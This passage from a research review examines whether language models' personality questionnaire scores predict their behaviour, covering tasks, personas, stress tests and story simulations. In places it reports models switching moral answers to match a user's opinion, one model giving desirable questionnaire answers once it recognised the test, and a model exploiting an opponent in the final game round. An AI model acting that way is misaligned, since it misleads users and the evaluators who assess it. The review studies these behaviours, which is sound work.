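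The way the questions were presented also affected the scores. In one mode, ChatGPT scored 80 out of 80 on a worry questionnaire when the questions came one by one and 16, the lowest possible score, when they came all at once. It often identified the complete questionnaires, so this looks like a far more extreme form of the shift towards desirable answers that Salecha and colleagues found. Gemini often identified them too, but its answers still indicated severe symptoms.

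To test whether the unhappy answers arise because each one makes the next more likely, the researchers put every question in a new conversation. On average, this made little difference to how often the themes of punishment, shame and replacement came up, and the themes were equally common in the first answer in both setups. However, they became more frequent as a continuous conversation went on. They also appeared in a simulated performance review, in more technical language.

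Khadangi and colleagues conclude that the models have a stable way of describing themselves, centred on the conflict between being useful and being constrained. They do not claim that the models suffer. Ordinary role-play could explain much of the same evidence. A model asked about its past can draw only on its training, which includes many accounts of what people tell therapists. Performance reviews usually cover limits and mistakes, so it is not very surprising that the same subjects come up there.

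In the client role, all three model families kept their usual Big Five profile of fairly low neuroticism and high agreeableness and openness. A tendency to worry and frequent symptoms of anxiety usually go together in people, and they also did in the simulated respondents that Serapio-García and colleagues created from short biographies. A client with severe anxiety and a calm temperament is therefore odd, which suggests that the models answered each questionnaire separately instead of playing one consistent person.

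## Behavioural tests of the reported profile

If a model's default profile reflects a disposition, it should affect what the model does as well as how it describes itself. For instance, an agreeable model should cooperate readily. Researchers check this by giving a model both a questionnaire and a task in which it must make a choice. They can then repeat the comparison while the model plays a persona.

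### Tasks borrowed from psychology

In the second part of *The Personality Illusion*, Han and colleagues tested 12 tuned models. Six were the small ones they had compared with base models, and the other six were larger, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Qwen3-235B. The researchers adapted tasks that psychologists use with people:

- **Risk-taking.** The model chooses how many of 32 face-down cards to turn over. Good cards earn points, while a bad card loses points and ends the game.
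- **Social bias.** The model assigns words such as "peace" and "hostile" to one of two social groups, which shows whether it links one group with unpleasant words.
- **Honesty.** The model answers a factual question, rates its confidence from 0 to 10, then sees its answer again and gives a second rating.
- **Sycophancy.** The model answers yes or no to a moral dilemma, then sees it again with a user's opinion in favour of the opposite answer. Switching counts as sycophancy.

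The honesty task provides two measures, overconfidence and inconsistency, so Han and colleagues had five outcomes to compare with six questionnaire scores (the Big Five and self-regulation). They used human research to predict the direction of nearly every link between a score and an outcome. For example, extraverted people tend to take more risks and conscientious people fewer. The researchers then checked whether each model's behaviour rose or fell with each trait score as predicted.

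### Links in both directions

About 24% of the links between traits and tasks were statistically significant. Of those, 52% ran in the direction found in people, compared with the 50% expected by chance. The percentages for individual traits imply about 84 significant links, 44 of them in the human direction.

If traits and behaviour were unrelated, only about 5% of the links should have been significant. The scores and the behaviour therefore seem to have varied together in some cases, but not consistently in the way they do in humans. Higher agreeableness was significantly associated with less sycophancy in the small models as a group, but with more in the large models.

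When Han and colleagues counted all links, significant or not, the share in the human direction ranged from 45% for neuroticism to 62% for agreeableness. Larger models matched the human direction more often than small ones, with 64% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 68% for GPT-4o and 82% for Qwen3-235B. Only Qwen3-235B's 95% confidence interval excluded 50%. Even if none of the 12 models had a real tendency to match people, the chance that at least one interval would lie wholly above 50% would be about one in four, so the Qwen result needs replication.

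The design also limits what the results can show about a default profile, because the analysis compared runs of the same model. Those runs differed only in system prompt, temperature and random draws, and the questionnaire and the tasks took place in separate conversations. If a model scores 4.3 for agreeableness in one run and 4.1 in another because of random draws, that difference can't carry over to a conversation about a moral dilemma, so no link should appear even if the model is always very agreeable. The near-chance result shows that small fluctuations in a score predict little, but it is weaker evidence about whether the score's average level predicts behaviour.

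Comparing different models tests the level more directly. Contreras did this with 25 models, using the questionnaire about chatbot behaviour and 2,500 replies to everyday prompts. People and AI judges agreed moderately well about how the models behaved (average correlation 0.51), so the models differed in ways that observers could see. The models' self-descriptions hardly matched those differences. Claude Opus 4.6 described itself as far less guarded than the average model, but people rated it slightly more guarded than average.

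Self-reports matched human ratings most closely on wordiness, with a correlation of 0.40, but with so few models even this could be chance. Models that called themselves wordy didn't reliably write more words. *AgentHabit* (2026) had a similar result for 14 models working as agents on everyday tasks. When the models picked their typical behaviour from a list, their answers only partly matched what they had done.

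### A persona that changes the answers

The third part of *The Personality Illusion* tested whether a persona would change a model's behaviour as well as its self-reports. One persona began "You are a character who is agreeable, supportive, compassionate." Another described someone disciplined and focused, to raise self-regulation. Han and colleagues tried three styles of prompt for each persona and measured how the agreeable one affected sycophancy and how the disciplined one affected risk-taking.

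They again used a logistic regression, this time to predict from a score whether the persona was present. An increase of one standard deviation in self-reported agreeableness multiplied the odds that it was present by about 52 (coefficient 3.95), while the same increase in sycophancy multiplied them by only 1.03 (coefficient 0.03). Results varied somewhat between prompt styles, and in one analysis the sycophancy coefficient reached a significant 0.32, which still multiplies the odds by only 1.4. The disciplined persona had no significant effect on risk-taking with any prompt style.

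Both personas pushed the models in a direction they already leaned, which left little room for change. Han and colleagues didn't test a rude or reckless character.

### Cooperation with and without a profile

Sakai and colleagues did push traits in both directions. After measuring the default profiles of GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4o and GPT-5, they had each model play the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. In each round, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect:

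| | Other player cooperates | Other player defects |
|---|---|---|
| Model cooperates | 3 points | 0 points |
| Model defects | 5 points | 1 point |

Defecting always scores higher within a single round, but two players who keep cooperating do better than two who keep defecting. The model knew that each game had ten rounds. Its opponent was a simple program that always cooperated, always defected, chose at random, copied the model's last move (tit-for-tat), or cooperated until the model defected and then always defected. The models played 100 games in each condition.

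With no profile in the prompt, GPT-4o and GPT-5 rarely cooperated with the program that always defected, while GPT-3.5-turbo cooperated with it more often. GPT-5 also tended to cooperate for nine rounds and defect in the last, when the opponent could no longer retaliate. Against tit-for-tat, this earns 9 × 3 + 5 = 32 points, compared with 30 for cooperating in all ten rounds.

When the researchers then put each model's own questionnaire scores in its prompt, all three models cooperated more. GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4o became more cooperative mainly towards the random player and the constant defector, which lowered their earnings. GPT-5 almost always cooperated with the three programs that reward cooperation, and so gave up its profitable last move, but it changed little towards the constant defector and only modestly towards the random player.

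This result counts against the idea that the profile already governs behaviour. If GPT-5 were already acting on an agreeableness of 4.27, telling it that score should make little difference. The scores seem to have worked as an instruction. The researchers could also have given the models an average human profile to find out how much of the effect came from these particular scores.

The final experiment varied one trait at a time, setting it to 1 or 5 and keeping the others at their measured values. Agreeableness had by far the largest effect. With agreeableness at 1, GPT-4o and GPT-5 never cooperated with anyone, and GPT-3.5-turbo cooperated less with every opponent. Raising agreeableness to 5 had a smaller effect, partly because its measured value was already above 4.2.

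Other traits mattered less, and their effects varied by model. Low extraversion reduced cooperation in GPT-3.5-turbo. In GPT-4o, high extraversion increased cooperation and high conscientiousness slightly reduced it. Setting neuroticism to 5, about three points above the default, had no significant overall effect in either older model. The effect was significant in GPT-5, as was nearly every change, though not against the constant defector or the random player.

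Sakai and colleagues argue that the models weren't just matching the word "agreeable" to the word "cooperate", because they adjusted their moves to their opponents. They did so in most conditions, but not in the most striking one, where the disagreeable GPT-4o and GPT-5 defected against everyone, which earns only 14 points against tit-for-tat. The researchers also write that the models showed no clearly exploitative behaviour, but defecting ten times against a player who always cooperates is as exploitative as this game allows.

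### When personas do change behaviour

The sycophancy and cooperation results conflict less than they appear to. In both studies, making an already agreeable model more agreeable had relatively little effect. The large effect in the cooperation study came from making the model disagreeable, which Han and colleagues didn't try. Cooperation is also close in meaning to agreeableness, whereas changing one's mind about a moral dilemma is not.

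The wording of the persona matters too. Okada, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?*, had Llama 3.3 70B choose among nine places to look for food. Places further along offered more points but carried a higher risk of predator attack. The researchers summarised each agent's choices with a number θ, where 1 means indifference to risk and lower values mean more caution. Without a persona, the model averaged 0.65, slightly more cautious than the human average of 0.74.

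They then compared three kinds of persona, each in five versions from cautious to bold. Across these versions, θ rose from 0 to 1.34 for personas that described an attitude to risk and an intention, but only from 0.07 to 0.92 for Big Five descriptions. Even the boldest Big Five description left the average agent mildly cautious. The comparison used only ten agents per version and a single model, but it is clear evidence that a persona can change choices as well as self-descriptions. It also suggests that broad trait descriptions have a weak effect on choices.

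### Possible reasons for the gap

Part of the gap may come from expecting too much of broad traits. Even in people, a Big Five score rarely correlates with a specific behaviour at more than about 0.20, according to Kocielnik and colleagues, whose team includes most of the researchers behind *The Personality Illusion*. In their follow-up with 11 models, they added questions about what the model intended to do in the task itself, such as whether it would turn over cards carefully.

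When the questions and the task were in the same conversation, stated intentions had an average correlation of 0.40 with behaviour on risk-taking, sycophancy and honesty. The most predictive Big Five traits correlated with behaviour at only 0.06 or 0.07. With about 54 runs per model, a correlation of 0.20, the size seen in humans, would often go undetected in a single model, but pooling all 11 models should have revealed it.

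The better result for intentions mostly disappeared when the questions and the task were in separate conversations. The correlation for sycophancy fell from 0.47 to −0.07, while the correlation for honesty fell only from 0.67 to 0.53. Across all tasks, the correlation for Qwen3-235B, the model that had matched people best in the earlier study, fell from 0.72 to −0.14. Asking a model about a policy seems to lead it to adopt that policy for the rest of the conversation. Personas made self-reports more consistent between conversations, but they didn't restore the link between self-reports and behaviour in any model where it had disappeared.

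Another possibility is that the links between traits and behaviour seen in people don't apply to models. In people, an anxious temperament may produce both worry and a need for approval, but training may not link the two in a model. This would explain why significant links ran in both directions, but not the results from Contreras, where the questionnaire items were directly about the behaviours that people then rated.

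The tasks may also be poor measures. The card game's prompt includes an instruction to maximise points, so a capable model can treat the game as an arithmetic problem. With one bad card in 32, a gain of 10 points for each good card and a loss of 100 for the bad one, the best choice is to turn over 21 or 22 cards, whatever the player's temperament. In the sycophancy task, a model that answered yes or no at random would switch half the time and appear moderately sycophantic. Asking the question twice without a user's opinion would show how often the model switches anyway.

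Meyer and colleagues found that response bias accounted for much of the apparent consistency in behavioural tasks as well as questionnaires, so a match between the two could come from a shared preference for certain options. Such a bias could also hide a real link. Response bias is a less likely explanation for the cooperation results, because a fixed preference for one option wouldn't make choices change with the agreeableness score in the prompt.

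The most pessimistic explanation is that post-training taught models how an assistant should describe itself without tying that description to anything else. Contreras's results fit this explanation best, since observers could see differences between models that did not appear in the models' self-reports. But models may still have consistent tendencies that their self-reports don't reflect. In *From Representations to Behaviors*, Zhang, Wang and Su (2026) found internal features for each Big Five trait in an 8-billion-parameter model. Strengthening or weakening these features shifted the model's choices in everyday situations towards or away from the trait. They selected the features partly for having this kind of effect, so the result shows that such tendencies can be controlled, not that they make up the model's default personality.

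For now, a model's default agreeableness score is a poor predictor of its behaviour, although an instruction to be disagreeable can be a very good predictor, at least in a game about cooperation.

### Why calm is hard to test

Low neuroticism is the hardest part of the profile to confirm from behaviour, because a person can feel worried, low or irritable and still make the same choices as anyone else. Human research provides no clear prediction of how neuroticism affects risk-taking, so Han and colleagues didn't predict a direction. Many outward signs of worry are also ambiguous in an assistant, which may apologise or double-check its work because post-training rewarded those habits.

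Even when researchers assign the trait, it is still unclear which behaviour to look for. *How memory can affect collective and cooperative behaviors* (2026) simulated agents that moved around and played cooperation games. Agents with higher assigned neuroticism cooperated somewhat less (a correlation of −0.23). They tended to move away from others, while neurotic people in a comparable experiment frequently switched strategies.

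A calm person and an anxious one may also behave alike until something goes wrong, so a good test needs some pressure. Soligo, Mikulik and Saunders (2026) have come closest to such a test in *Gemma Needs Help*. They gave nine models tasks that included impossible number puzzles, and rejected every answer for up to eight turns. Claude Sonnet 4 rated the distress in each reply from 0 to 10.

Gemma 3 27B scored 5 or more in over 70% of the eight-turn conversations, with replies ranging from harsh self-criticism to incoherent pleading. Gemini models also became very self-critical. The rate was below 1% for every model outside these two families, including Claude, GPT and Grok models. Most of the models therefore behaved as calmly as their usual questionnaire profile suggests, at least in this situation.

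Questionnaire scores match behaviour for some of the exceptions but not others. Gemma 3 was among the highest scorers on the Russian version of the Eysenck test, and GPT-5.2, which stayed almost entirely technical under pressure, was among the lowest. But Gemini kept a fairly low neuroticism score on the Big Five even when playing a therapy client with severe anxiety. Nobody has yet given the same set of models both a balanced neuroticism scale and this kind of stress test.

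Timing may explain some of the mismatch. Testers usually give questionnaires in new conversations, but Gemma's average distress score rose from 1.5 in its first reply to 5.5 in its eighth, after seven rejections. A model rating "I get stressed out easily" at the start of a conversation has no record of how it reacts to those rejections.

Training can also remove the signs that a behavioural test relies on. Soligo and colleagues trained Gemma on 280 pairs of calm and frustrated replies, which cut its rate of high distress across all their tests from 35% to 0.3%. They worried that the training had only hidden the distress, so they looked for emotion in the model's internal activity and found less of it there too. But when they made the retrained model continue a reply that was already very distressed, 38% of its continuations scored 5 or more.

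## Simulated stories and social networks

Most behavioural tests give a model one isolated task, such as a card game or a moral dilemma. In a simulated story or social network, the model plays a character over many turns, alongside other characters with their own aims. This is closer to ordinary role-play but harder to interpret. If a character backs down in an argument, the cause may be the persona, the model's default personality or the situation.

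### Averages over random personas

*Inertia in Moral and Value Judgments of Large Language Models* (Lee, Lee and Cho, 2024) was an early attempt to separate the model from the persona, and it looked at values rather than actions. The study gave seven models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus, 200 random personas that combined details such as age, income, religion and country. The models then answered two questionnaires about values, choosing one of six options for each item. On average, about 60% of the answers fell on a single option.

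To compare values, the researchers calculated an inertia index

I = 1 − H / log₂ 6,

where H is the entropy of the answers, a measure of how evenly they are spread over the six options. The index is 0 if the spread is even and 1 if every answer is the same. It was 0.46 for avoiding harm and 0.50 for fairness, but only 0.17 to 0.20 for authority, purity and loyalty to one's group. Some values moved a great deal. In a subset of three models, the average score for tradition was 2.48 for non-religious personas and 4.32 for Orthodox ones.

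Lee and colleagues interpret the concentrated answers as a default that persists under any persona. But people of every age and religion mostly disapprove of hurting a defenceless animal, so a model that played each persona perfectly would also give concentrated answers. The researchers also found correlations above 0.99 between three separate sets of 200 personas. This is weak evidence of a default, because averages over 200 randomly drawn people barely change from one sample to the next.

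### Freezing a story and replaying it

A better test would take one character at one moment and remove only the persona. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) do this with fiction in *ANIMASK*. They used 20 English short stories published in 2026 and 20 unpublished Chinese drama scripts, after checking that none of the models they tested had memorised the texts. They stopped each story 50% to 70% of the way through and kept the original continuation for comparison.

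A model then turned the first part into a simulated world, with a persona card for each main character. Each card covers the character's values, manner of speaking, relationships, secrets, physical limits and things the character doesn't know. This is much more detail than an age and an occupation, which matters because detailed personas brought questionnaire scores closer to human norms in experiments by Bai and colleagues.

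In each replay, one of six models, such as GPT-5.5 or Claude Sonnet 5, played all the main characters. Another model, the worldkeeper, decided who acted next, worked out the consequences and played the minor characters. Nobody directed the plot. A replay ended when the central tension or all the goals were settled, when two rounds passed without any real change, or when it reached its round limit. Each of the six models replayed 40 stories, for a total of 240 replays.

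A judge model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, selected 3,846 decisions with something at stake. For each one, the researchers replaced the persona card with "You are a character in this story" and had the same model make the decision again. The model still had the character's name, location, memories of events and the story so far. The second decision therefore shows how the Assistant persona acts when it has the character's facts but not their personality.

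The judge placed every action on a five-step scale of how hard the character pushes:

| Label | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Yield | gives way, or drops a claim or plan |
| Hold | waits, watches or puts off acting |
| Press | pursues a goal by ordinary means, such as asking or negotiating |
| Oppose | openly refuses, accuses or makes demands |
| Cross | uses force, threats, theft or deception, or breaks a rule |

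Without seeing the action, the judge also chose the label that best fitted the persona card, and could add a neighbouring label if the card clearly supported it. If I is this set of acceptable labels, y the label of the character's action and y⁰ the label of the action without the persona, the two main measures are

adherence = P(y ∈ I)

efficacy = P(y ∈ I and y⁰ ≠ y).

Adherence is how often the character acts as the persona implies. Efficacy is how often it does so and would have acted differently without the persona. A character can have high adherence and low efficacy if the model's default already suits the role.

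### One decision, with and without the persona

In one story, the restorers Caspar Wick and Nell Sorrel have finished a job in Lady Isolde Varne's manor and want to collect their pay and leave. In round 13 of the GPT-5.5 replay, Isolde orders that the front door stay shut and that the two wait in separate rooms. Caspar's card ranks solidarity and protecting companions above comfort, so the judge chose "oppose" as the only acceptable label.

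With the persona, Caspar refused and insisted that he and Nell stay together. Without it, he walked towards the foyer as ordered while looking for exits, which the judge labelled "press". The decision therefore counts towards both adherence and efficacy.

The second label is debatable, because the judge's checklist classes complying under pressure as "yield", and the "yield" question comes before the "press" question. Both labels differ from "oppose", so the choice doesn't change the result here, but it shows how much interpretation the scale requires.

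The version without the persona also came after twelve rounds in which Caspar had acted with it, so any influence the card had on those rounds remained. Zhang and colleagues therefore treat efficacy as a lower bound on how often the persona made a difference and adherence as an upper bound. For GPT-5.5, the bounds are 17% and 86%.

Even the lower bound could be too high, because some labels would change by chance at a temperature of 0.7. Repeating each decision with the persona still in place would show how many.

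### How often the persona made a difference

To check that characters hadn't forgotten who they were, the researchers interviewed them at five points in each replay, using separate copies so that the interviews couldn't affect the story. Average scores for knowledge, relationships and traits ranged from 87 to 96 out of 100 and showed no general decline. The main analysis covers the 2,824 decisions by characters who passed this check.

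| Model | Adherence | Efficacy | Default already fits the persona | Disagreements in which the action fits the persona |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 86% | 17% | 74% | 65% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 83% | 16% | 73% | 59% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 83% | 7% | 81% | 36% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 86% | 18% | 74% | 68% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 80% | 16% | 72% | 54% |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 84% | 16% | 74% | 60% |

In 74 of every 100 decisions by GPT-5.5, the model's default choice already fitted the persona. In the other 26, the character followed the persona 17 times, repeated the default 6 times and did something else 3 times. Efficacy is low mainly because the persona and the default rarely differed. When they did, characters usually followed the persona, except in Gemini.

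Zhang and colleagues conclude that the model already behaves mostly as the persona prescribes. The situation could also explain much of this agreement between behavior and persona. "Press" was the best-fitting label for 53% of decisions, so a program that always chose it would be right more than half the time without any information about the character.

*The Story Shapes the Agent* (2026) compared three investigation games with the same choices and resources but different plots: a disease outbreak, a computer fault and a murder. Over 1,890 sessions with three models and ten personas, the plot explained 5 to 31 times as much of the variation in behaviour as the persona did. *ANIMASK* keeps the situation the same in both conditions, so a choice that almost any character would make in that situation counts as agreement between persona and default. Giving the same decision to a character with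 a very different card would help separate the effect of the situation from that of the default personality.

In a small case study in *Behavioral Assurance for Socially Deployed AI Agents*, Brennan and Cheong (2026) asked a sceptical character and an earnest one, both running on the same model, about a coworker who takes credit for the user's work. Both recommended a calm, direct conversation and suggested nearly the same words. The sceptic added advice about collecting evidence and going to a manager. The shared advice may come from the model's default, but two sensible people with different temperaments might also agree on it.

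### Softened and strengthened actions

The decisions in which the persona implied crossing a line are the clearest sign of a limit on role-play. The table groups all the decisions by the label that best fitted the card. The last column is calculated from the others.

| Best-fitting label | Share of decisions | Action matched | Default matched | Action was weaker | Action was stronger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
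| Yield | 4.5% | 67% | 59% | 0% | 33% |
| Hold | 6.8% | 69% | 66% | 3% | 28% |
| Press | 52.9% | 86% | 80% | 3% | 11% |
| Oppose | 18.3% | 85% | 70% | 8% | 7% |
| Cross | 17.5% | 80% | 66% | 20% | 0% |

Characters softened 20% of the actions that should have crossed a line. The rate was 36% for GPT-5.5 and 13% to 21% for the other five models. The researchers interpret this to mean that the persona determines who the character is and the model limits how far the character will go.

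The limit is loose. Even without a persona, the models crossed the line in 66% of these decisions, and the persona raised this to 80%. "Cross" is also the top of the scale, so any other choice is softer. At the other end of the scale, characters who should have given way pushed harder 33% of the time.

With each row weighted by its share of decisions, the action was weaker than the best-fitting label about 7% of the time and stronger about 10% of the time. By this measure, characters with a persona were not timid overall. They moved towards the middle of the scale from both ends, which would also happen if the judge sometimes misread the cards.

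The results without a persona are better evidence of caution. The default action was weaker than the one the persona implied in about one in six decisions and stronger in one in ten. Adding the persona moved the average action up by 0.12 to 0.23 of a step in five of the models, but by only 0.03 in Gemini.

Some characters described themselves as ruthless but didn't act that way. Isolde's card places her own supremacy above any moral restraint, and in the Claude replay she affirmed this in every interview, scoring 100 for traits. Yet when the situation called for force, she acted more cautiously, and so did the version without her persona. Across characters, interview scores for traits barely correlated with efficacy (−0.22 to +0.09). But most of those scores were near the maximum, and a correlation is hard to detect when scores vary so little.

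### Stories that stall

Small differences between decisions could add up over a whole story. When a judge rated how settled each story's central tension was, 39 of the 40 originals (98%) scored at least 6 out of 7, compared with 44 of the 240 replays (18%). By a separate measure, only seven of the replays ended with a character achieving a goal.

Of the 240 replays, 118 reached a standstill and 102 were still going when they ran out of rounds or time. In one script, a man makes a secretary an offer that would save her cousin. In the original story, she accepts and is engaged to him two years later. In the replays with all six models, she neither accepts nor refuses.

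By the end, the replays, especially the scripts, were also darker and less warm than the originals. The gap arose because the originals became about 1.5 points brighter on a seven-point scale as their troubles ended, while the replays hardly changed from where they had started, in the middle of those troubles.

Personas reduced some of the drift. The researchers replayed all 40 stories using GPT-5.5 without persona cards, and these versions were further from the originals than those with cards. Adding the cards closed about a quarter of the gap in how settled the tension was and in how much was happening, but made no measurable difference to mood or warmth.

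It is less certain that the rest of the gap comes from the models' defaults. The acting instructions allow caution, hesitation and waiting, and tell the model never to add drama for its own sake. All six models had the same instructions and worldkeeper, so their agreement can't rule out either as a cause. Authors also plan their endings, while characters who act only on their own motives have no reason to provide one. People improvising the same roles might stall too, but the study didn't include them for comparison.

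### How far to trust the judge

One judge model produced nearly all these measurements, and it comes from the same company as one of the six actors. Zhang and colleagues checked it by labelling 300 decisions themselves and used kappa to measure agreement, where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match.

The judge's kappa with the human majority was 0.71 for the characters' actions, 0.66 for the actions without a persona, and 0.54 for the label that best fitted the card. The three researchers agreed with one another less on all three, at 0.51, 0.43 and 0.51. The judge is therefore about as good as a person at this task, but people often disagree about what a character should do.

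In the checked sample, which included extra disagreements and rare labels, efficacy was 0.25 by the judge's labels and 0.18 by the human labels, while adherence was 0.69 and 0.73, respectively. If the same pattern holds in the full data, the persona changed decisions slightly less often than the judge's labels indicate, which would strengthen the researchers' main conclusion.

### Playing villains

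Villain roles depend on threats and deception, which ordinary stories call for only occasionally. In *Too Good to be Bad*, Yi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) tested 800 character portrayals based on existing fiction, 200 at each of four moral levels. They told each model it was an expert actor, gave it a character profile and a scene, and had another model list where the response was out of character.

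The score for each portrayal was

S = 5 − 0.5D − 0.1M + 0.15T,

where D is the total severity of the errors, M is the severity of the worst one and T is the number of times the character speaks. For example, two errors of severity 3 and 2 in a scene with six speaking turns give 5 − 2.5 − 0.3 + 0.9 = 3.1.

| Moral level | Average score |
|---|---|
| Moral paragons | 3.21 |
| Flawed but good | 3.14 |
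| Egoists | 2.71 |
| Villains | 2.62 |

Most of the decline comes between flawed-but-good characters and egoists, so the models' difficulty seems to start with selfishness rather than evil. Letting models reason first didn't help. Their difficulty with selfish characters fits the questionnaire studies in which models found antagonistic characters harder to play than anxious ones.

Four extra speaking turns add 0.6 points to a score, as much as the gap between paragons and villains, so the comparison depends on whether villains speak as often as heroes. Models also made errors with virtuous traits, and their portrayals of loyal moral paragons lost slightly more points (3.43) than those of manipulative villains (3.39).

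Yi and colleagues blame safety training, partly because Claude models played villains worse than their general ability would suggest. But DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-Max had the two lowest scores, and the study doesn't compare any model before and after such training.

*Identifying and Mitigating Bottlenecks in Role-Playing Agents* (2026) does make that comparison. Preference training with DPO improved role-play scores for both moral and immoral characters, but it helped the moral ones more, widening the gap from 4.53 to 7.63 points. Fidelity to the character fell substantially for immoral characters and rose slightly for moral ones. Preference training therefore seems to cause part of the gap, although more than half of it existed beforehand.

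### Why caution is not calmness

The villain study also shows why these results provide little evidence about low neuroticism. In one scene, two schemers are supposed to outwit each other. Claude Opus 4.1 had them trade insults and physical threats instead, while GLM-4.6 wrote a tense battle of wits. Anger counts towards neuroticism, so replacing a cold manipulator with someone prone to rage makes the character less calm.

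The *ANIMASK* scale can't detect such a change. It counts deception and credible threats as "cross" and open accusations as "oppose", so replacing a lie with a furious accusation would register as caution.

As in other behavioural tests, an action alone doesn't show the feeling behind it. Someone who waits outside a locked room may be relaxed or terrified, and both would get the label "hold". A cautious default could also reflect agreeableness, low assertiveness or the instruction not to add drama.

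*How Affect Propagates among LLM Agents* (2026) separates feelings from actions more clearly. In its simulated crowd, agents with a neurotic disposition and agents with a stable one heard the same alarm. On average, the neurotic agents rated their feelings at −0.60 for pleasantness and 0.80 for arousal, compared with −0.20 and 0.37 for the stable agents. This shows that a model can play a character who reacts strongly to a threat.

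When the researchers gave both agents the same panicked internal state, the neurotic one looked distressed and moved agitatedly, while the stable one kept a neutral face and walked on purposefully. The model played stability partly through outward calm, even when the character was supposed to be panicking.

The *ANIMASK* transcripts could support a more direct test, because they include private thoughts that the other characters can't see. For example, when Caspar refuses to leave Nell, he is thinking about how houses swallow people. Comparing the worry in such thoughts with the worry each persona card implies would show whether characters are calmer than they should be.

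### Who gets the comments

In a social network, the model behind a character can also affect how others respond to it. Roytburg and Ippolito (2026), in *Disentangling Models from Personas in Heterogeneous LLM Simulations*, built a network of AI agents running on two, three or four different models. Each persona came from Moltbook, a real social platform for AI agents, and consisted of a name, a short biography and up to five earlier posts. The researchers rotated the models among the personas, then measured how many comments each agent received per post.

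The table shows how much of the variation in comments per post was explained by the model and how much by the persona. The last two columns show how well each predicted held-out data, after adjusting for differences between runs.

| Models present | Model | Persona | Model, held-back data | Persona, held-back data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 10.2% | 8.6% | 6.7% | 6.8% |
| Three | 15.6% | 7.0% | 14.9% | 2.5% |
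| Four | 31.7% | 5.6% | 31.6% | −7.0% |

A negative figure means the prediction was worse than guessing the average. With two models present, the model and the persona were about equally informative on the held-back data, but with four, only the model helped.

The researchers suggest that the model matters more as the mixture grows, but much of the increase may depend on which models were present rather than how many. Agents running on OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b attracted far more comments than the rest, and that model took part in 40 of the 100 two-model runs, 54 of the 90 three-model runs and all 24 of the four-model runs in the table. In the four-model runs, whether an agent used gpt-oss alone explained 28.8% of the variation.

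The attraction came mostly from the posts themselves. The writing style and length of an agent's posts best predicted comments, and adding the model's name barely improved the predictions. Platform design also mattered. In one test, agents running on Qwen lost their preference for gpt-oss posts when every agent saw posts in the same order.

These percentages measure popularity among other language models rather than personality, since a calm agent could receive many comments or none. The persona had little effect on how many comments the posts received, but it did show in the writing. A classifier could tell which of 43 personas had written a text 32.6% of the time, compared with 2.3% for random guessing.
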